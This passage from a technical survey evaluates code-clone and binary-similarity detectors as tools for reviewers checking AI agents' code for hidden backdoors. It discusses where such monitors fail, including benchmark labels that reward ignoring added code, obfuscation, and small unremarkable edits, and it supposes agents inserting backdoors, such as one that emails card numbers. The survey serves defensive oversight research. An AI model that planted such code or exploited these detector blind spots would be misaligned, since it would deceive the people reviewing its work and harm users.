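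There is only weak evidence that LLaMA 3 finds matching programs more accurately in AI-written code than in human-written code. The AI-written set, GPTCloneBench, contained no non-matching pairs, so it could be used to measure only recall, and a detector that labels every pair a match has perfect recall. CodeBERT's recall of 0.998 on this set is hard to interpret for the same reason. The two sets' labels also differ in quality, since nine judges checked the GPTCloneBench pairs by hand. LLaMA 3 may have scored lower on the human-written set because it correctly rejected pairs that were wrongly labelled as matches.

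Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues (2026) report stronger results in *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning*. They used GPTCloneBench and Kamino, a set of 78,771 matching pairs of Python programs that were written by language models and passed unit tests. They trained their detector only on matching pairs. One part of the training penalty pulls the two embeddings of a pair together, while two other parts keep the embeddings varied so that the network doesn't give every program the same one. They started from CodeBERT and applied the penalty at each of its layers, with more weight on the later ones.

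| Test set | Contrastive CodeBERT | Penalty at every layer | Penalty at last layer only | DeepSeek-R1 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 0.899 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.900 |
| Java | 0.804 | 0.968 | 0.973 | 0.879 |
| Python | 0.777 | 0.920 | 0.953 | 0.778 |
| C | 0.570 | 0.866 | 0.928 | 0.715 |
| Kamino (Python) | 0.873 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.956 |

These F1 scores are high, but the layer-wise idea in the title does not explain them, because the simpler version that used only the last layer scored higher in every row. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Marchezan and colleagues report each embedding detector at the threshold that worked best on each test set, while someone checking new code would have to pick a threshold in advance. The best thresholds for the layer-wise version ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. DeepSeek-R1, an open language model, had no such tuning, but it had helped write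 the Kamino programs. When the layer-wise detector was trained only on Python, its best F1 was 0.925 on C# and just over 0.7 on C.

Speed favours embeddings. The detector processed about 44,000 pairs in under ten minutes, while the language models took dozens of hours.

### Programs that are nearly the same

A detector meant to find backdoors most needs to separate programs that look alike but behave differently, but the benchmarks contain few such pairs. Most take their non-matching pairs from different tasks, so a detector can do well by telling a sorting routine from a file copier. Zhu and colleagues could not find enough non-matching pairs in CodeNet that were more than 60% similar, and their main test included only 3 among its 700 non-matching pairs. Marchezan and colleagues warn that very dissimilar non-matching pairs may teach a model to rely on trivial cues.

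Under some labels, a detector even loses points for correctly finding a difference between two programs. In contest data, two programs count as matching if both pass the judge's tests. Zhu and colleagues point out that a language model may reject a pair because only one of the programs can handle input spread over several lines. The difference is real, but the benchmark counts the rejection as an error if the contest never used such input. A program with a backdoor that no test triggers would also pass, and would be labelled a match for any other program that passes.

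One pair in BigCloneBench comes closer to a hidden function. The first method copies a file, and the second copies a file and also imports a security certificate into the program's store of trusted keys. BigCloneBench labels the pair a match, so ASTNN with contrastive training was marked wrong for classifying it as a non-match. Kitsios and colleagues examined 37 file-copying pairs that were labeled matches but that this version of ASTNN had rejected, and found that 33 did not match under the stricter definition.

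None of these researchers tested pairs in which one program had a planted backdoor, so the following points about backdoors are inferences. If a program and a copy with an extra function are labeled as a match, the training penalty is lowest when their embeddings are identical, which favors embeddings that omit the extra function. Marchezan and colleagues trained only on matching pairs, which does not directly train the network to separate a program from a slightly altered copy.

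Better labels might fix part of this, and some models can already find small differences when given both programs. When Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul ran GPT-4o on their sample, it classified two palindrome-checking functions as not matching because one contained a logical error. Both researchers had marked the pair as a match, and they then changed their verdict.

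## How accurately compiled programs can be matched

Many people who rely on a program have only its compiled form, the binary. Security researchers therefore compare binaries too, mostly to find known flaws. When someone discovers a vulnerability in a widely used library such as OpenSSL, nobody has a list of all the routers and cameras that contain a copy, so an analyst can compile the vulnerable function and search the devices' software for functions that resemble it.

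### One source, many binaries

The search is difficult because compilers can translate the same source code into machine instructions in many ways. GCC and Clang, two common compilers, choose different instructions and arrange branches differently. Each also has several optimisation levels, from O0, which follows the source closely, to O3, which rearranges the code heavily for speed. Different processor types (architectures) need different instructions, and 32-bit and 64-bit versions of a program store some values in different sizes.

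Compiling can remove differences between authors' code as well as add new ones. Without optimisation, the short shipping-fee function compiles to about four basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that always execute from start to end. One tests the zone, two set the base fee, and one returns the total. An optimising compiler can load both base fees and select one with a single conditional instruction. This removes the jumps, so the control-flow graph shrinks to one block. The compiler can do the same to the honest rewrite, whose source code scored only 0.33 against the original, and the two may end up with the same instructions.

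*VSIM* (Wang and Lin, 2026) gives an example of two functions compiled with Clang at O0 for a 64-bit processor and with GCC at O3 for a 32-bit one. Clang's code multiplied *x* by 3 and tested whether *y* was at least 8, while GCC's added *x* to 2*x* and tested whether *y* was at most 7. GCC also inlined one function, copying its whole body into the function that called it. Inlining causes matching tools the most trouble because the calling function then contains instructions from another function.

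### Fuzzy hashes and control-flow fingerprints

An ordinary hash of a file usually changes completely if one byte changes. A fuzzy hash is designed to give similar files similar hashes, and malware analysts have long used fuzzy hashing tools such as ssdeep. *EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found fuzzy hashes of raw bytes can be too sensitive to small edits and to compiler optimisation.

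Other tools compare control-flow graphs. BinDiff puts the graphs of two programs into a standard form and pairs up functions whose graphs have approximately the same shape. FunctionSimSearch, an open-source tool from Google, reduces each function to a 128-bit fingerprint so that it can search a large collection quickly. *Graph Matching Networks for Learning the Similarity of Graph Structured Objects* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. For each block, the tool lists how many links each block within three steps has, and hashes the list. It also hashes every run of three instruction types. Each feature counts toward a 0 or a 1 at each of the 128 bits, with a learned weight, and the value with more total weight is used for that bit. Two functions count as similar if their fingerprints differ in only a few bits.

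Voting makes the fingerprint stable. If a function has 200 features and a compiler adds four more, most bits keep their value. Hidden code that added four features would also leave most bits unchanged.

### Embeddings of instructions and graphs

Most recent tools learn an embedding for each function, as the source-code detectors do. Some treat instructions as text. Asm2Vec learns a vector for each instruction from the instructions around it, much as early language software did for words. SAFE processes a function's instructions in sequence, and jTrans and CLAP use transformers, the type of network behind language models. Trex also uses a transformer, but it learns partly from short records of what code does when it runs.

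Gemini and HermesSim use graph neural networks, which start with a vector for each node. In Gemini, each node is a block of the control-flow graph, and its vector contains a few hand-picked features of that block. In each round, the network updates every node's vector using messages computed from its neighbours' vectors. After five rounds, a node's vector can reflect everything within five links of it. The network then combines all the node vectors into one embedding for the function.

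HermesSim represents code as a "semantics-oriented graph". This graph breaks instructions into their parts, links the parts that depend on each other, and leaves out details that don't affect what the code computes. In principle, it should change less than a control-flow graph when a compiler reorders or replaces instructions.

### How a graph matching network finds a part with no counterpart

An embedding network processes each function separately, so anything it leaves out of the embedding is lost before the comparison begins. The graph matching network of Li and colleagues processes two graphs together. In every round, each node is also compared with all the nodes of the other graph. If *h*ᵢ is the vector of node *i*, *h*ⱼ is the vector of a node *j* in the other graph, and *s* measures the similarity of two vectors, the network computes

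```
weight of j for i:    a(j→i) = exp(s(hᵢ, hⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(s(hᵢ, hₖ))
leftover for i:       hᵢ − Σⱼ a(j→i) hⱼ
```

where the sums run over all nodes of the other graph. The weights add up to 1, and the nodes most similar to *i* get most of the weight. The weighted sum is therefore the nearest thing to *i* that the other graph can offer, and the leftover is the part of *i* that it does not account for.

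Suppose an old program has two nodes, with vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), and a new version has the same two plus an added node at (−2, −2). Let *s* be minus the squared distance between two vectors. The new version's node at (4, 0) is at distance zero from its old counterpart, so that counterpart gets practically all the weight and the leftover is practically zero. The added node is equally far from both old nodes, so each gets a weight of one half. Their average is (2, 2), and the leftover is (−4, −4).

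The leftover goes into the node's update and then into the messages to its neighbours, so the difference grows over the rounds. If the two graphs match perfectly, all the leftovers are zero and the graphs keep identical vectors. The network compares the graphs in both directions, so a deleted safety check would produce a leftover in the old version's graph.

That sounds close to what a search for hidden code needs, but the network still outputs only one score for the pair. Li and colleagues also plotted the weights for some small artificial graphs. The weights lined up the nodes well when the graphs matched, but tended to concentrate on nodes with many links when the graphs didn't match, so a reviewer could not identify the suspicious part just by looking at such a plot.

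The differences the network detects depend on its training. In one experiment on random graphs of 20 or 50 nodes, Li and colleagues trained networks to rate a copy with one link replaced as more similar to the original than a copy with two replaced. The matching network reached an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 0.89 to 0.96 for an embedding network, so it can learn to detect very small changes. In the training on compiled code, however, two binaries of the same function counted as similar whatever the compiler had done to them, so the network learned to ignore many differences.

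The compiled functions used for training and testing all came from ffmpeg, a video-processing program. Using the same program for both probably made the test easier. The matching network reached an AUC of 0.993, the embedding network 0.977 and FunctionSimSearch 0.961. The matching network is slow. For two graphs of 55 nodes each, about the average here, it compares 3,025 pairs of nodes in each round, and it must start again for every new pair of functions. Li and colleagues suggest using a faster method to draw up a shortlist.

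### EXHIB

Fan and colleagues built the EXHIB benchmark to test tools on a wider range of differences than recompilation produces. They distinguish three levels. Low-level differences come from the compiler, its settings and the processor, mid-level differences come from obfuscation, and high-level differences come from people independently writing programs for the same task.

Three of the benchmark's five datasets cover the low level. The standard dataset has 1.6 million functions from 181 open-source libraries, compiled for three architectures with eight compiler versions and five optimisation levels. The firmware dataset has about 20,000 functions from example software for small devices, built with the manufacturers' own tools, and the malware dataset has about 6,000 functions from published malware source code. The obfuscated dataset has 139,000 functions from ordinary open-source code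 that was disguised with three obfuscation tools. The semantic dataset covers the high level with 4,165 functions from AtCoder, a programming-contest site. Its matching pairs are two people's accepted solutions to the same problem, and its non-matching pairs are solutions to different problems.

The nine models included two that use fuzzy hashing, FCatalog and FunctionSimSearch. Before testing the models on part of each dataset, Fan and colleagues trained them on a separate part, except for Trex, which was already trained, and FCatalog, which needs no training. The table gives AUC, except in the last column. The standard, firmware and malware scores are for pairs that differed in several compilation settings at once.

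| Model | Standard | Firmware | Malware | Obfuscated | Semantic | Semantic, recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCatalog | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| FunctionSimSearch | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Massarelli et al. | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Gemini | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
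| SAFE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Zeek | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Trex | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| HermesSim | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

HermesSim had the best or joint-best score on every dataset except the semantic one, where five models beat it and FCatalog tied with it. It scored perfectly on obfuscated code, but it had been trained on code obfuscated with the same tools, so this result does not show how well it would handle unfamiliar obfuscation. One of those tools, Tigress, also barely hindered matching, since every trained model, at its best settings, scored at least 0.98 on code obfuscated with it.

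A model can have a high AUC and still often fail to rank the right function first. On the standard dataset, Gemini had an AUC of 0.90 but ranked the right function first for only 47% of queries. The hybrid model by Massarelli and colleagues had an AUC of 0.88 and ranked it first for 31%.

Fan and colleagues examined the matching pairs that HermesSim scored lowest to find out why it did so badly on the semantic dataset. The same function appeared in all five of the lowest-scoring pairs. It solves an easy problem: whether a train from station X to station Y stops at station Z. The function moves the train one station at a time in a loop and checks whether it reaches Z. Most other solutions have no loop and just test whether Z lies between X and Y. HermesSim's graph is good at preserving the features of a piece of source code that survive compilation, but these programs have very few such features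 in common.

Trex gave most of the same pairs higher scores. Fan and colleagues believe this is because Trex learns from records of running code, which can look alike even when the instructions differ. That may be part of the reason, but SAFE and Gemini use no such records and had slightly higher AUCs than Trex on this dataset.

The semantic dataset comes closest to the case of a reviewer who has an AI agent's program but no trusted earlier version. The reviewer could have a second author write a program for the same task and compare the two. This can work only if honest solutions to the same task look more alike than solutions to different tasks. SAFE, the best model by AUC, scored a matching pair above a non-matching one 86% of the time, but no model ranked a matching solution first for more than 34% of the functions. A reviewer who treated a low score as suspicious would therefore often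 suspect honest code.

Like most of the source-code benchmarks, the semantic dataset pairs non-matching programs from different problems, so no score in the table measures whether a model can tell a sabotaged solution from an honest one. Fan and colleagues also split the dataset by submission, so the models could train on some solutions to a problem and be tested on others. Kitsios and colleagues found that source-code detectors did much worse on tasks they hadn't been trained on, so scores on new problems might be even lower. On the other hand, EXHIB included no large language models, and the best of those Zhu and colleagues tested did well at comparing the source code of contest programs.

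### Inlining and large pools

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*. They built BinAtlas, a dataset of 12,453 binaries and 7.3 million functions compiled in 320 different ways, and tested nine tools on it. One was DeJina, their own adaptation of a source-code embedding model. DeJina works on decompiled code, which is source-like text that a tool reconstructs from the binary.

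The table shows recall@1 for the five tools that can compare code for different processors. The correct match could differ from the query in any compilation setting.

| Tool | 10,000 candidates, inlining off | 10,000 candidates, inlining on | 100,000 candidates, inlining on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeJina | 0.900 | 0.847 | 0.778 |
| HermesSim | 0.885 | 0.814 | 0.750 |
| Graph matching network | 0.450 | 0.422 | 0.286 |
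| Gemini | 0.154 | 0.123 | 0.097 |
| SAFE | 0.055 | 0.037 | 0.025 |

SAFE had the highest AUC on EXHIB's semantic dataset but was nearly useless here. The graph matching network did much worse than HermesSim, so comparing two graphs node by node does not guarantee better results than a good embedding. According to Shi and colleagues, DeJina and HermesSim succeeded because both first translate the machine code into a more abstract form that looks much the same on every processor.

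The study's companion page, *A Deep Dive to Explore the Reason for the Performance Decline*, shows why accuracy falls quickly and then more slowly as the pool of candidates grows. If, for a given query, a random wrong candidate has a chance *P* of scoring above the right match, and the candidates are independent, the right match stays first among *n* wrong ones with probability (1 − *P*)ⁿ. When *P* is one in a thousand, that probability is 90% for 100 wrong candidates and almost zero for 10,000. When *P* is one in a million, it is still 99% for 10,000. Difficult queries, which have a high *P*, therefore fail first, leaving easier ones that mostly fail only when the pool is very large.

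To find out why the tools failed, Shi and colleagues examined queries where the two versions of a function differed only in optimisation level, yet the right function was not in the top ten. In more than 80% of the failures of HermesSim and DeJina, the compiler had inlined different functions into the two versions, compared with 33% of all queries. Neither tool failed when the same functions had been inlined into both versions.

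The failures also had much more code from functions that were inlined into only one of the two versions. Shi and colleagues measured this code, in instructions, as a share of the two versions' average size. The share averaged 24% across all queries, but 73% in HermesSim's failures and 78% in DeJina's. The best tools can thus still recognise a function that has gained a lot of outside code. This helps in finding known functions, but an inserted backdoor usually adds much less code, so the tools may also match a backdoored function to its original.

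### VSIM and LENA

Two methods published in 2026 handle these compiler effects differently. VSIM, by Wang and Lin, uses no machine learning. It analyses each basic block with symbolic execution, which expresses what the instructions compute as formulas over unknown inputs. It then discards memory addresses, which vary between compilations, and keeps the other values the block stores and constants from its branch conditions.

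VSIM quickly checks whether two formulas agree by evaluating them on the same random numbers. In Wang and Lin's example, the numbers are 57, 44, 13, 81 and 52. The expressions `2 * t` and `t + t`, the earlier example of a Type 4 clone, would both give 26, 88, 104, 114 and 162 after sorting, so VSIM would treat them as the same value. Testing five inputs is much faster than proving that two formulas are equivalent, but it doesn't guarantee that they are.

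The set of all these values is the function's fingerprint. VSIM also adds the values of any functions it calls, up to three levels down, so that it matters less whether a compiler has inlined them. The similarity of two fingerprints *A* and *B* is

```
similarity(A, B) = Σ W(v) over values in both / Σ W(v) over values in either
W(v) = 1 / ln(occurrences of v + 1)
```

This is the score from the shipping-fee example, except that rare values count for more. The number 0 appears in so many functions that it does little to tell them apart.

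Wang and Lin searched for functions compiled at O0 among 10,000 candidates compiled at O3. VSIM's recall@1 was 0.545, about the same as CLAP's 0.548 and well above jTrans's 0.374. Against O2 candidates, VSIM led CLAP by 0.642 to 0.596. Its advantage was clearer when the compilers also varied. Across 16 combinations of compiler versions, VSIM scored between 0.61 and 0.71, CLAP between 0.55 and 0.60, and jTrans between 0.08 and 0.44. Wang and Lin think jTrans did badly because it had not seen those compilers in training. VSIM uses no training data, so a new compiler release cannot cause this problem. On code for different processors, VSIM and a graph matching network were about equally accurate (0.63 and 0.61, with only 101 candidates), but VSIM took 15 seconds and the network took 1,005.

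In *LENA*, by contrast, Amouei, Fung and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.2 to translate optimised machine code back into its unoptimised (O0) form. The idea is that a model that can undo optimisation has learned which parts of a function matter. A smaller network then turns the model's internal vectors into one embedding for the function. The larger LENA model improved average recall@1 over CLAP, which they call the best earlier method, by 10.45% on GCC binaries, 5.36% on Clang binaries and 8.55% across compilers.

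Amouei and colleagues also point out a weakness in how researchers score such tools. Two candidates can receive exactly the same similarity score, for example because of rounding, and the software then orders them arbitrarily. At the extreme, a tool that gave every function the same score could look perfect if the right answer happened to come first in the file. They propose a measure that gives a correct match less credit when many other functions share its score.

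LENA scored lower on vulnerable functions than its reputation on ordinary matching might suggest. Amouei and colleagues report R-precision, which is the share of the top 20 results that are right if the pool contains 20 right answers, for example. On two collections of known vulnerabilities, LENA raised the average R-precision from 0.41 to 0.44 and from 0.56 to 0.61.

### Known vulnerabilities in firmware

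Shi and colleagues used a second dataset, BinAres, to test how well the tools find real vulnerabilities. They extracted 3.7 million functions from 58 firmware images, the software packages that run devices such as routers, and searched them for copies of 54 functions with known flaws. Three security experts spent more than 300 hours checking over 10,000 candidates by hand and found 1,442 true copies, about one in every 2,500 extracted functions.

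Combining the rankings of HermesSim and DeJina gave the best result. On average, the top 25 results for a query contained 76% of the true copies, and 64% of those results were correct. HermesSim alone found 68% of the copies, with 56% of its results correct, and the graph matching network found only 16%. The combination's top 50 results contained 92% of the copies, but fewer than half of those results were correct. For the two best tools, taking a fixed number of results worked better than taking every result above a fixed similarity threshold, even when Shi and colleagues picked the threshold that gave each tool its highest F1. Those thresholds were 0.49 for HermesSim and 0.79 for DeJina, so the two tools' scores are not directly comparable.

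In *Understanding Binary Code Similarity for Real-World Vulnerability Detection*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale, with about 60,000 firmware images from 200 vendors. They unpacked 46,802 of the images and used HermesSim to search them for 402 known vulnerabilities in nine libraries. There were too many results to check by hand, so they labelled functions automatically, using function names and version numbers that the manufacturers had left in the binaries. About 97% of the binaries had lost at least their main symbol information, so the labelled functions may not be typical of the rest.

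The study measures accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which scores each search as 1 divided by the position of the right answer (1 for first place, 0.5 for second) and averages the scores. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on the version of the vulnerable function, its size, the compiler and its settings, and the number of functions to search. Taking queries from representative real binaries raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.818 to 0.981. Identifying the right library first and searching only within it improved the score by 18.5%.

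These gains suggest that much of the difficulty comes from not knowing how a program was built. A reviewer of an AI agent's code usually knows this and, with access to the source, can compile the old and new versions with the same compiler and settings. This avoids most of the differences that these tools learn to ignore. Two independently written programs would still differ, as they do in EXHIB's semantic dataset.

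### Finding a known function and finding an addition

After a tool finds a copy of a vulnerable function, the analyst still has to check whether the copy contains the flaw, because the manufacturer may have fixed it. Shi and colleagues checked 500 confirmed copies by hand and found the vulnerability in only 280, or 56%. The others contained a fix or came from a version older than the flaw. The tools could not tell these cases apart, because a fix often changes only a few instructions. The earlier *Understanding the AI-powered Binary Code Similarity Detection* (2024), which searched firmware for ten vulnerabilities, also concluded that the tools needed to improve before they could do this job.

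A small backdoor added to an existing function poses the same problem, since a tool that works well will still report a match. High recall in these studies means that a tool can find a known function after a compiler has changed it. None of the studies measured how often a tool detects code that someone has added to the function.

Shi and colleagues also examined the 500 highest-ranked functions that were not copies, to see whether the tools could find the same kind of flaw in unrelated code. Only one had a similar vulnerability, an incorrect check of another function's return value. They recommend tools that compare fragments within functions. They also report that in preliminary experiments, language models were good at checking whether a match was genuine and vulnerable.

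*Behavioral Containment* (2026) first locates the counterpart of a source function in the binary, then compares that compiled function with both the vulnerable and the patched source code to decide which version the manufacturer used. This requires the analyst to have both versions in advance, but with a new backdoor, the analyst has at most the clean one.

Most of these results leave out very short functions, which contain too little to tell them apart reliably. Shi and colleagues removed functions with fewer than five basic blocks from BinAtlas, which cut it from 27.8 million functions to 7.3 million, and Fan and colleagues applied the same limit to EXHIB. This limit would have excluded the temperature and shipping-fee functions, along with many functions large enough to hold a line that emails a card number to the developer.

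## What happens to accuracy when code is disguised

In most tests so far, programs differed because compilers and programmers work differently, and nobody was trying to fool the detector. Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Same Same But Different*, point out that research on clone detection does not consider an opponent.

Malware authors are opponents of this kind. Security software often recognises malware by its form, so an author who changes the form but not the behaviour can keep using a program that analysts have already catalogued. Software can make these changes automatically, so new variants take little effort to produce. But disguise doesn't prove bad intent. *ORCAS* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2018 the developers of roughly half of Google Play apps with over 10 million downloads obfuscated them to deter copying.

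To measure how disguise affects a detector, researchers take ordinary programs and generate disguised variants that should behave identically. They know which original each variant came from, so they can check the detector's answer for every pair. They then compare its accuracy with and without the disguise.

### Six detectors and eight kinds of change

In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied eight kinds of behaviour-preserving change to 620 binaries of common software, such as the web server nginx and the compression tool gzip, to produce 9,565 variants. Four of their six detectors (Gemini, SAFE, Asm2Vec and Trex) also appear in the EXHIB benchmark. The other two were Genius, which uses control-flow graphs, and BinShot, which uses a transformer.

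Losses in recall ranged from 0.001 to 0.936. In the worst case, one detector's recall fell from 0.972 to 0.036, so it went from missing about 3 matches in 100 to missing about 96. The same change reduced the other five detectors' recall by at most 0.067. Another group of changes reduced recall more widely, with losses between 0.074 and 0.682.

No detector was robust to every change. The detector with the worst single result was comparatively steady against a different group of changes, which reduced the recall of two others by more than two-thirds. Uhm and colleagues attribute these differences to the design of each detector, especially which features of the code it uses. A change can make a detector useless if it alters features the detector depends on, but otherwise it does little harm. An average over all the changes would therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector would do against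 an opponent who can try several.

The researchers also produced the opposite error by altering functions so that one detector would wrongly match them to one of ten unrelated target functions. This worked in 61% to 98% of attempts, depending on the target, under the tightest limit on added code, and in at least 98.9% under the loosest. Successful alterations added about 15 instructions on average. The same altered functions fooled the other five detectors much less often. Accuracy stayed above 85% in 44 of the 50 combinations of detector and target, although it was 56% in the worst.

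The study probably understates what a determined opponent could do, because it left out encryption, commercial protection tools, and packing, which compresses a program so that its real code appears only when it runs. But it may also overstate the effect of the disguises it did test, because Uhm and colleagues did not formally verify all the changes. A few variants may behave differently from their originals, and a detector would be right to reject those.

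### HermesSim's perfect score

Differences between the two studies may explain why HermesSim scored perfectly on the obfuscated code in EXHIB despite these losses. Uhm and colleagues did not test HermesSim, and the studies had only some kinds of change in common. Fan and colleagues also trained their models on about 93,000 obfuscated functions from other projects, whereas Uhm and colleagues left a systematic study of such training to future work.

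The studies also use different measures, so their results could both be correct for the same detector. Unlike AUC, recall depends on a threshold. Suppose a detector scores matching pairs 0.9 and other pairs 0.2, and reports a match above 0.7. If a disguise lowers every matching pair to 0.5, recall falls from 1 to 0, but AUC stays at 1 because the matching pairs still rank above the rest.

The papers include a test of one of these explanations, the choice of model. Six other models in EXHIB had the same training and were tested on the same obfuscated pairs, but their AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Training on obfuscated samples is therefore not enough for a perfect score, and something about HermesSim itself, probably its graph, must have helped.

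Neither study trained the same model both with and without obfuscated code, so how much the training contributed is unknown. Trex, which Fan and colleagues did not retrain, scored only 0.75. This is weak evidence that training helps, because it concerns one model and Trex's developers had already worked with some of the same obfuscated programs. The effects of the different code changes are just as hard to isolate. One detector tested in both studies had an AUC of 0.84 on EXHIB's obfuscated code but lost 0.72 of its recall in Uhm and colleagues' worst test for it. The threshold, the training or the mix of changes could explain the gap.

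### Normalising programs before comparison

One defence is normalisation, which rewrites both programs into a standard form before comparing them. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have tested it on student assignments with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares sequences of tokens.

In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, Sağlam and Schmid (2025) disguised copies of students' programs and used JPlag to measure each copy's similarity to its source. They tested two defences. One is a normalisation step aimed at one type of automatic disguise. The other, match merging, is more general and joins neighbouring matches across small gaps. The table gives the range of median similarities across assignments. Without a defence, unrelated solutions to the same assignment had median similarities between 0% and 16%.

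| Disguise | No defence | Normalisation | Match merging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type that normalisation targets, Java | 5–20% | 97–100% | 22–58% | 97–100% |
| Type that normalisation targets, C++ | 19% | 39–43% | 39–41% | 74–75% |
| Automatic refactoring, Java | 14–35% | 13–34% | 25–43% | 25–41% |
| Rewriting by GPT-4, Java and C++ | 20–67% | 15–69% | 23–84% | 19–83% |

On one assignment, the undefended detector rated disguised copies as less similar to their sources than unrelated solutions were to each other. Normalisation almost completely undid this disguise in Java, but it did not help against refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour.

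Maisch and colleagues built a broader normaliser, Nocte, to handle refactoring. It turns each program into a code property graph and applies 14 rewriting rules, repeating each until it makes no more changes. One rule turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop. Another removes negated conditions, so `if not t then q else p` becomes `if t then p else q`.

Nocte also deletes statements that have no effect on the program's state and puts independent statements in a fixed order. It then converts the graph into tokens for JPlag. With Nocte, the median similarity of automatically disguised copies was 76 to 99 percentage points higher than that of unrelated programs. However, Nocte also made unrelated programs look slightly more alike.

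The refactoring test favoured Nocte because it included only kinds of refactoring that the rules can reverse. Maisch (2024) conceded in an earlier thesis on the method, *Preventing Refactoring Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detection through Graph-Based Structural Normalization*, that no set of rules can cover every possible change.

Nocte had a negligible effect on programs rewritten by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in all three assignments tested. GPT-4 had sometimes changed the algorithm or replaced code with calls to library functions, and Maisch and colleagues consider these changes outside Nocte's scope. The defences that Sağlam and Schmid tested widened the gap between GPT-4's rewrites and unrelated programs by at most 19 percentage points, mostly through match merging. GPT-4 may also have changed what some programs do, so a few of the low scores could be correct.

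### Steadier graphs and altered training samples

Another approach is to compare features that change less when code is disguised. *ORCAS* replaces the links of the control-flow graph with dominance relations. Block A dominates block B if every path from the start of the function to B passes through A. In the temperature function, the test `t < LIMIT` dominates `show(d)` because the program cannot display anything without first running the test.

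Wang and colleagues tested whether these relations are steadier, using about 1,800 functions and their disguised versions. They counted the fewest edits (adding, deleting or relabeling a node or link) needed to turn one graph into the other. For functions with more than 150 blocks, control-flow graphs needed 1,084 edits on average. Dominance trees needed 828, which is 24% fewer, but the disguise still changed them a great deal.

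When code was disguised in three ways at once, ORCAS scored an average of 12.1% higher than the best earlier methods on a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. On a new collection of obfuscated real vulnerabilities, its recall was up to 43% higher.

Developers can also add disguised programs to a detector's training data. Uhm and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, and EXHIB's results do not isolate its effect. It could even make hidden functions harder to find because, like the clone benchmarks, it may teach the network to ignore added code.

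### Language models that undo obfuscation

A language model can also try to restore the original code before the comparison. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned to clean up obfuscated source code and, in some settings, did better than compiler optimisers.

Compiled code is harder. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) introduces BinDeObfBench, a benchmark built from 2,092 contest programs. Its makers disguised the programs with six techniques, singly and in every combination, and gave language models the decompiled result to clean up. Decompiled code usually won't run, so they could not test whether the cleaned version still did the same thing. They estimated it with a score instead:

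```
score = 0.55 × similarity of embeddings
      + 0.45 × (features in both versions / features in either version)
```

The features are parameters, global variables, function calls and return values. With a single disguise, the best average score was 78.2%, from a small model trained for this task. The disguised code scored 71.7% before any model processed it, so the gain was only 6.5 points.

DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, made the code much easier to read. On a standard estimate of reading effort, the original programs averaged about 78,000, the disguised ones 257,000 and DeepSeek-R1's versions 86,000. But its score for preserving meaning was 69.7%, slightly lower than the score for leaving the code unchanged. With all six disguises combined, DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 62.9%, while the specially trained model fell to 58.3%. On malware, DeepSeek-R1 reduced the estimated reading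 effort by about 60% but had trouble preserving the meaning of some disguised arithmetic.

The general models in this test, which also included GPT-4o and o1, are well behind today's best, so current results may be much better. The kind of error still matters when searching for hidden functions, because a model that produces clean, readable code by dropping a branch it could not interpret may have dropped the backdoor. The benchmark also does not measure whether a similarity detector finds more correct matches after a model cleans the code.

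### From malware to coding agents

Disguise helps malware escape a search for known bad programs, but it attracts attention when a reviewer compares an agent's code with a trusted reference. In that setting, a detector that stopped recognising 96% of equivalent functions would raise many false alarms. A false match, by contrast, could hide something from the reviewer. Uhm and colleagues produced false matches by making functions resemble unrelated ones, but they did not try to make a backdoored function resemble its clean version.

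Heavy disguise may also be easy to notice in source code meant for review. Sağlam and Schmid found that, with their defences on, one automatic method of disguise has to change a program so much more to get past JPlag that the program's size or number of tokens easily reveals it. Other disguises are less conspicuous. In BinDeObfBench, the average reading effort for code with a single disguise ranged from slightly less than the original's to nearly seven times as much, depending on the technique. Those figures are for decompiled code, and none of these studies asked reviewers to pick out disguised source code. Reviewers can also notice odd code only if they look at it, and most of the agents' pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined had no recorded review.

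Of these tests, GPT-4's rewrites most closely resemble the code an agent would produce. The prompts asked only for changes that kept the program's behaviour, but the rewrites' median similarity to the original was as low as 20% on one assignment. An agent that honestly refactors a file at a user's request could produce equally low scores. Fresh programs from the same model also vary too much to serve as a close reference. When GPT-4 wrote several solutions from one assignment description, their median similarity to each other was 20% to 33%, compared with 0% to 6% for students' solutions.

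A harmful change may also need no disguise if it is as small and ordinary as the line that gave zone 9 free shipping. These studies did not test such changes, because they measured only whether detectors still recognise a function whose behaviour has not changed.

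## Searches for hidden functions in compiled and released software

In early searches for hidden functions in real products, researchers often examined the firmware of routers and cameras. Manufacturers rarely publish the source code for this firmware, and one backdoor can expose every device that runs the firmware.

### Two firmware tools from 2017

Thomas, Garcia and Chothia built *HumIDIFy* (2017) to find programs that do more than their purpose requires. The tool first identifies a program's purpose, then compares the program with a hand-written profile of what such programs normally do.

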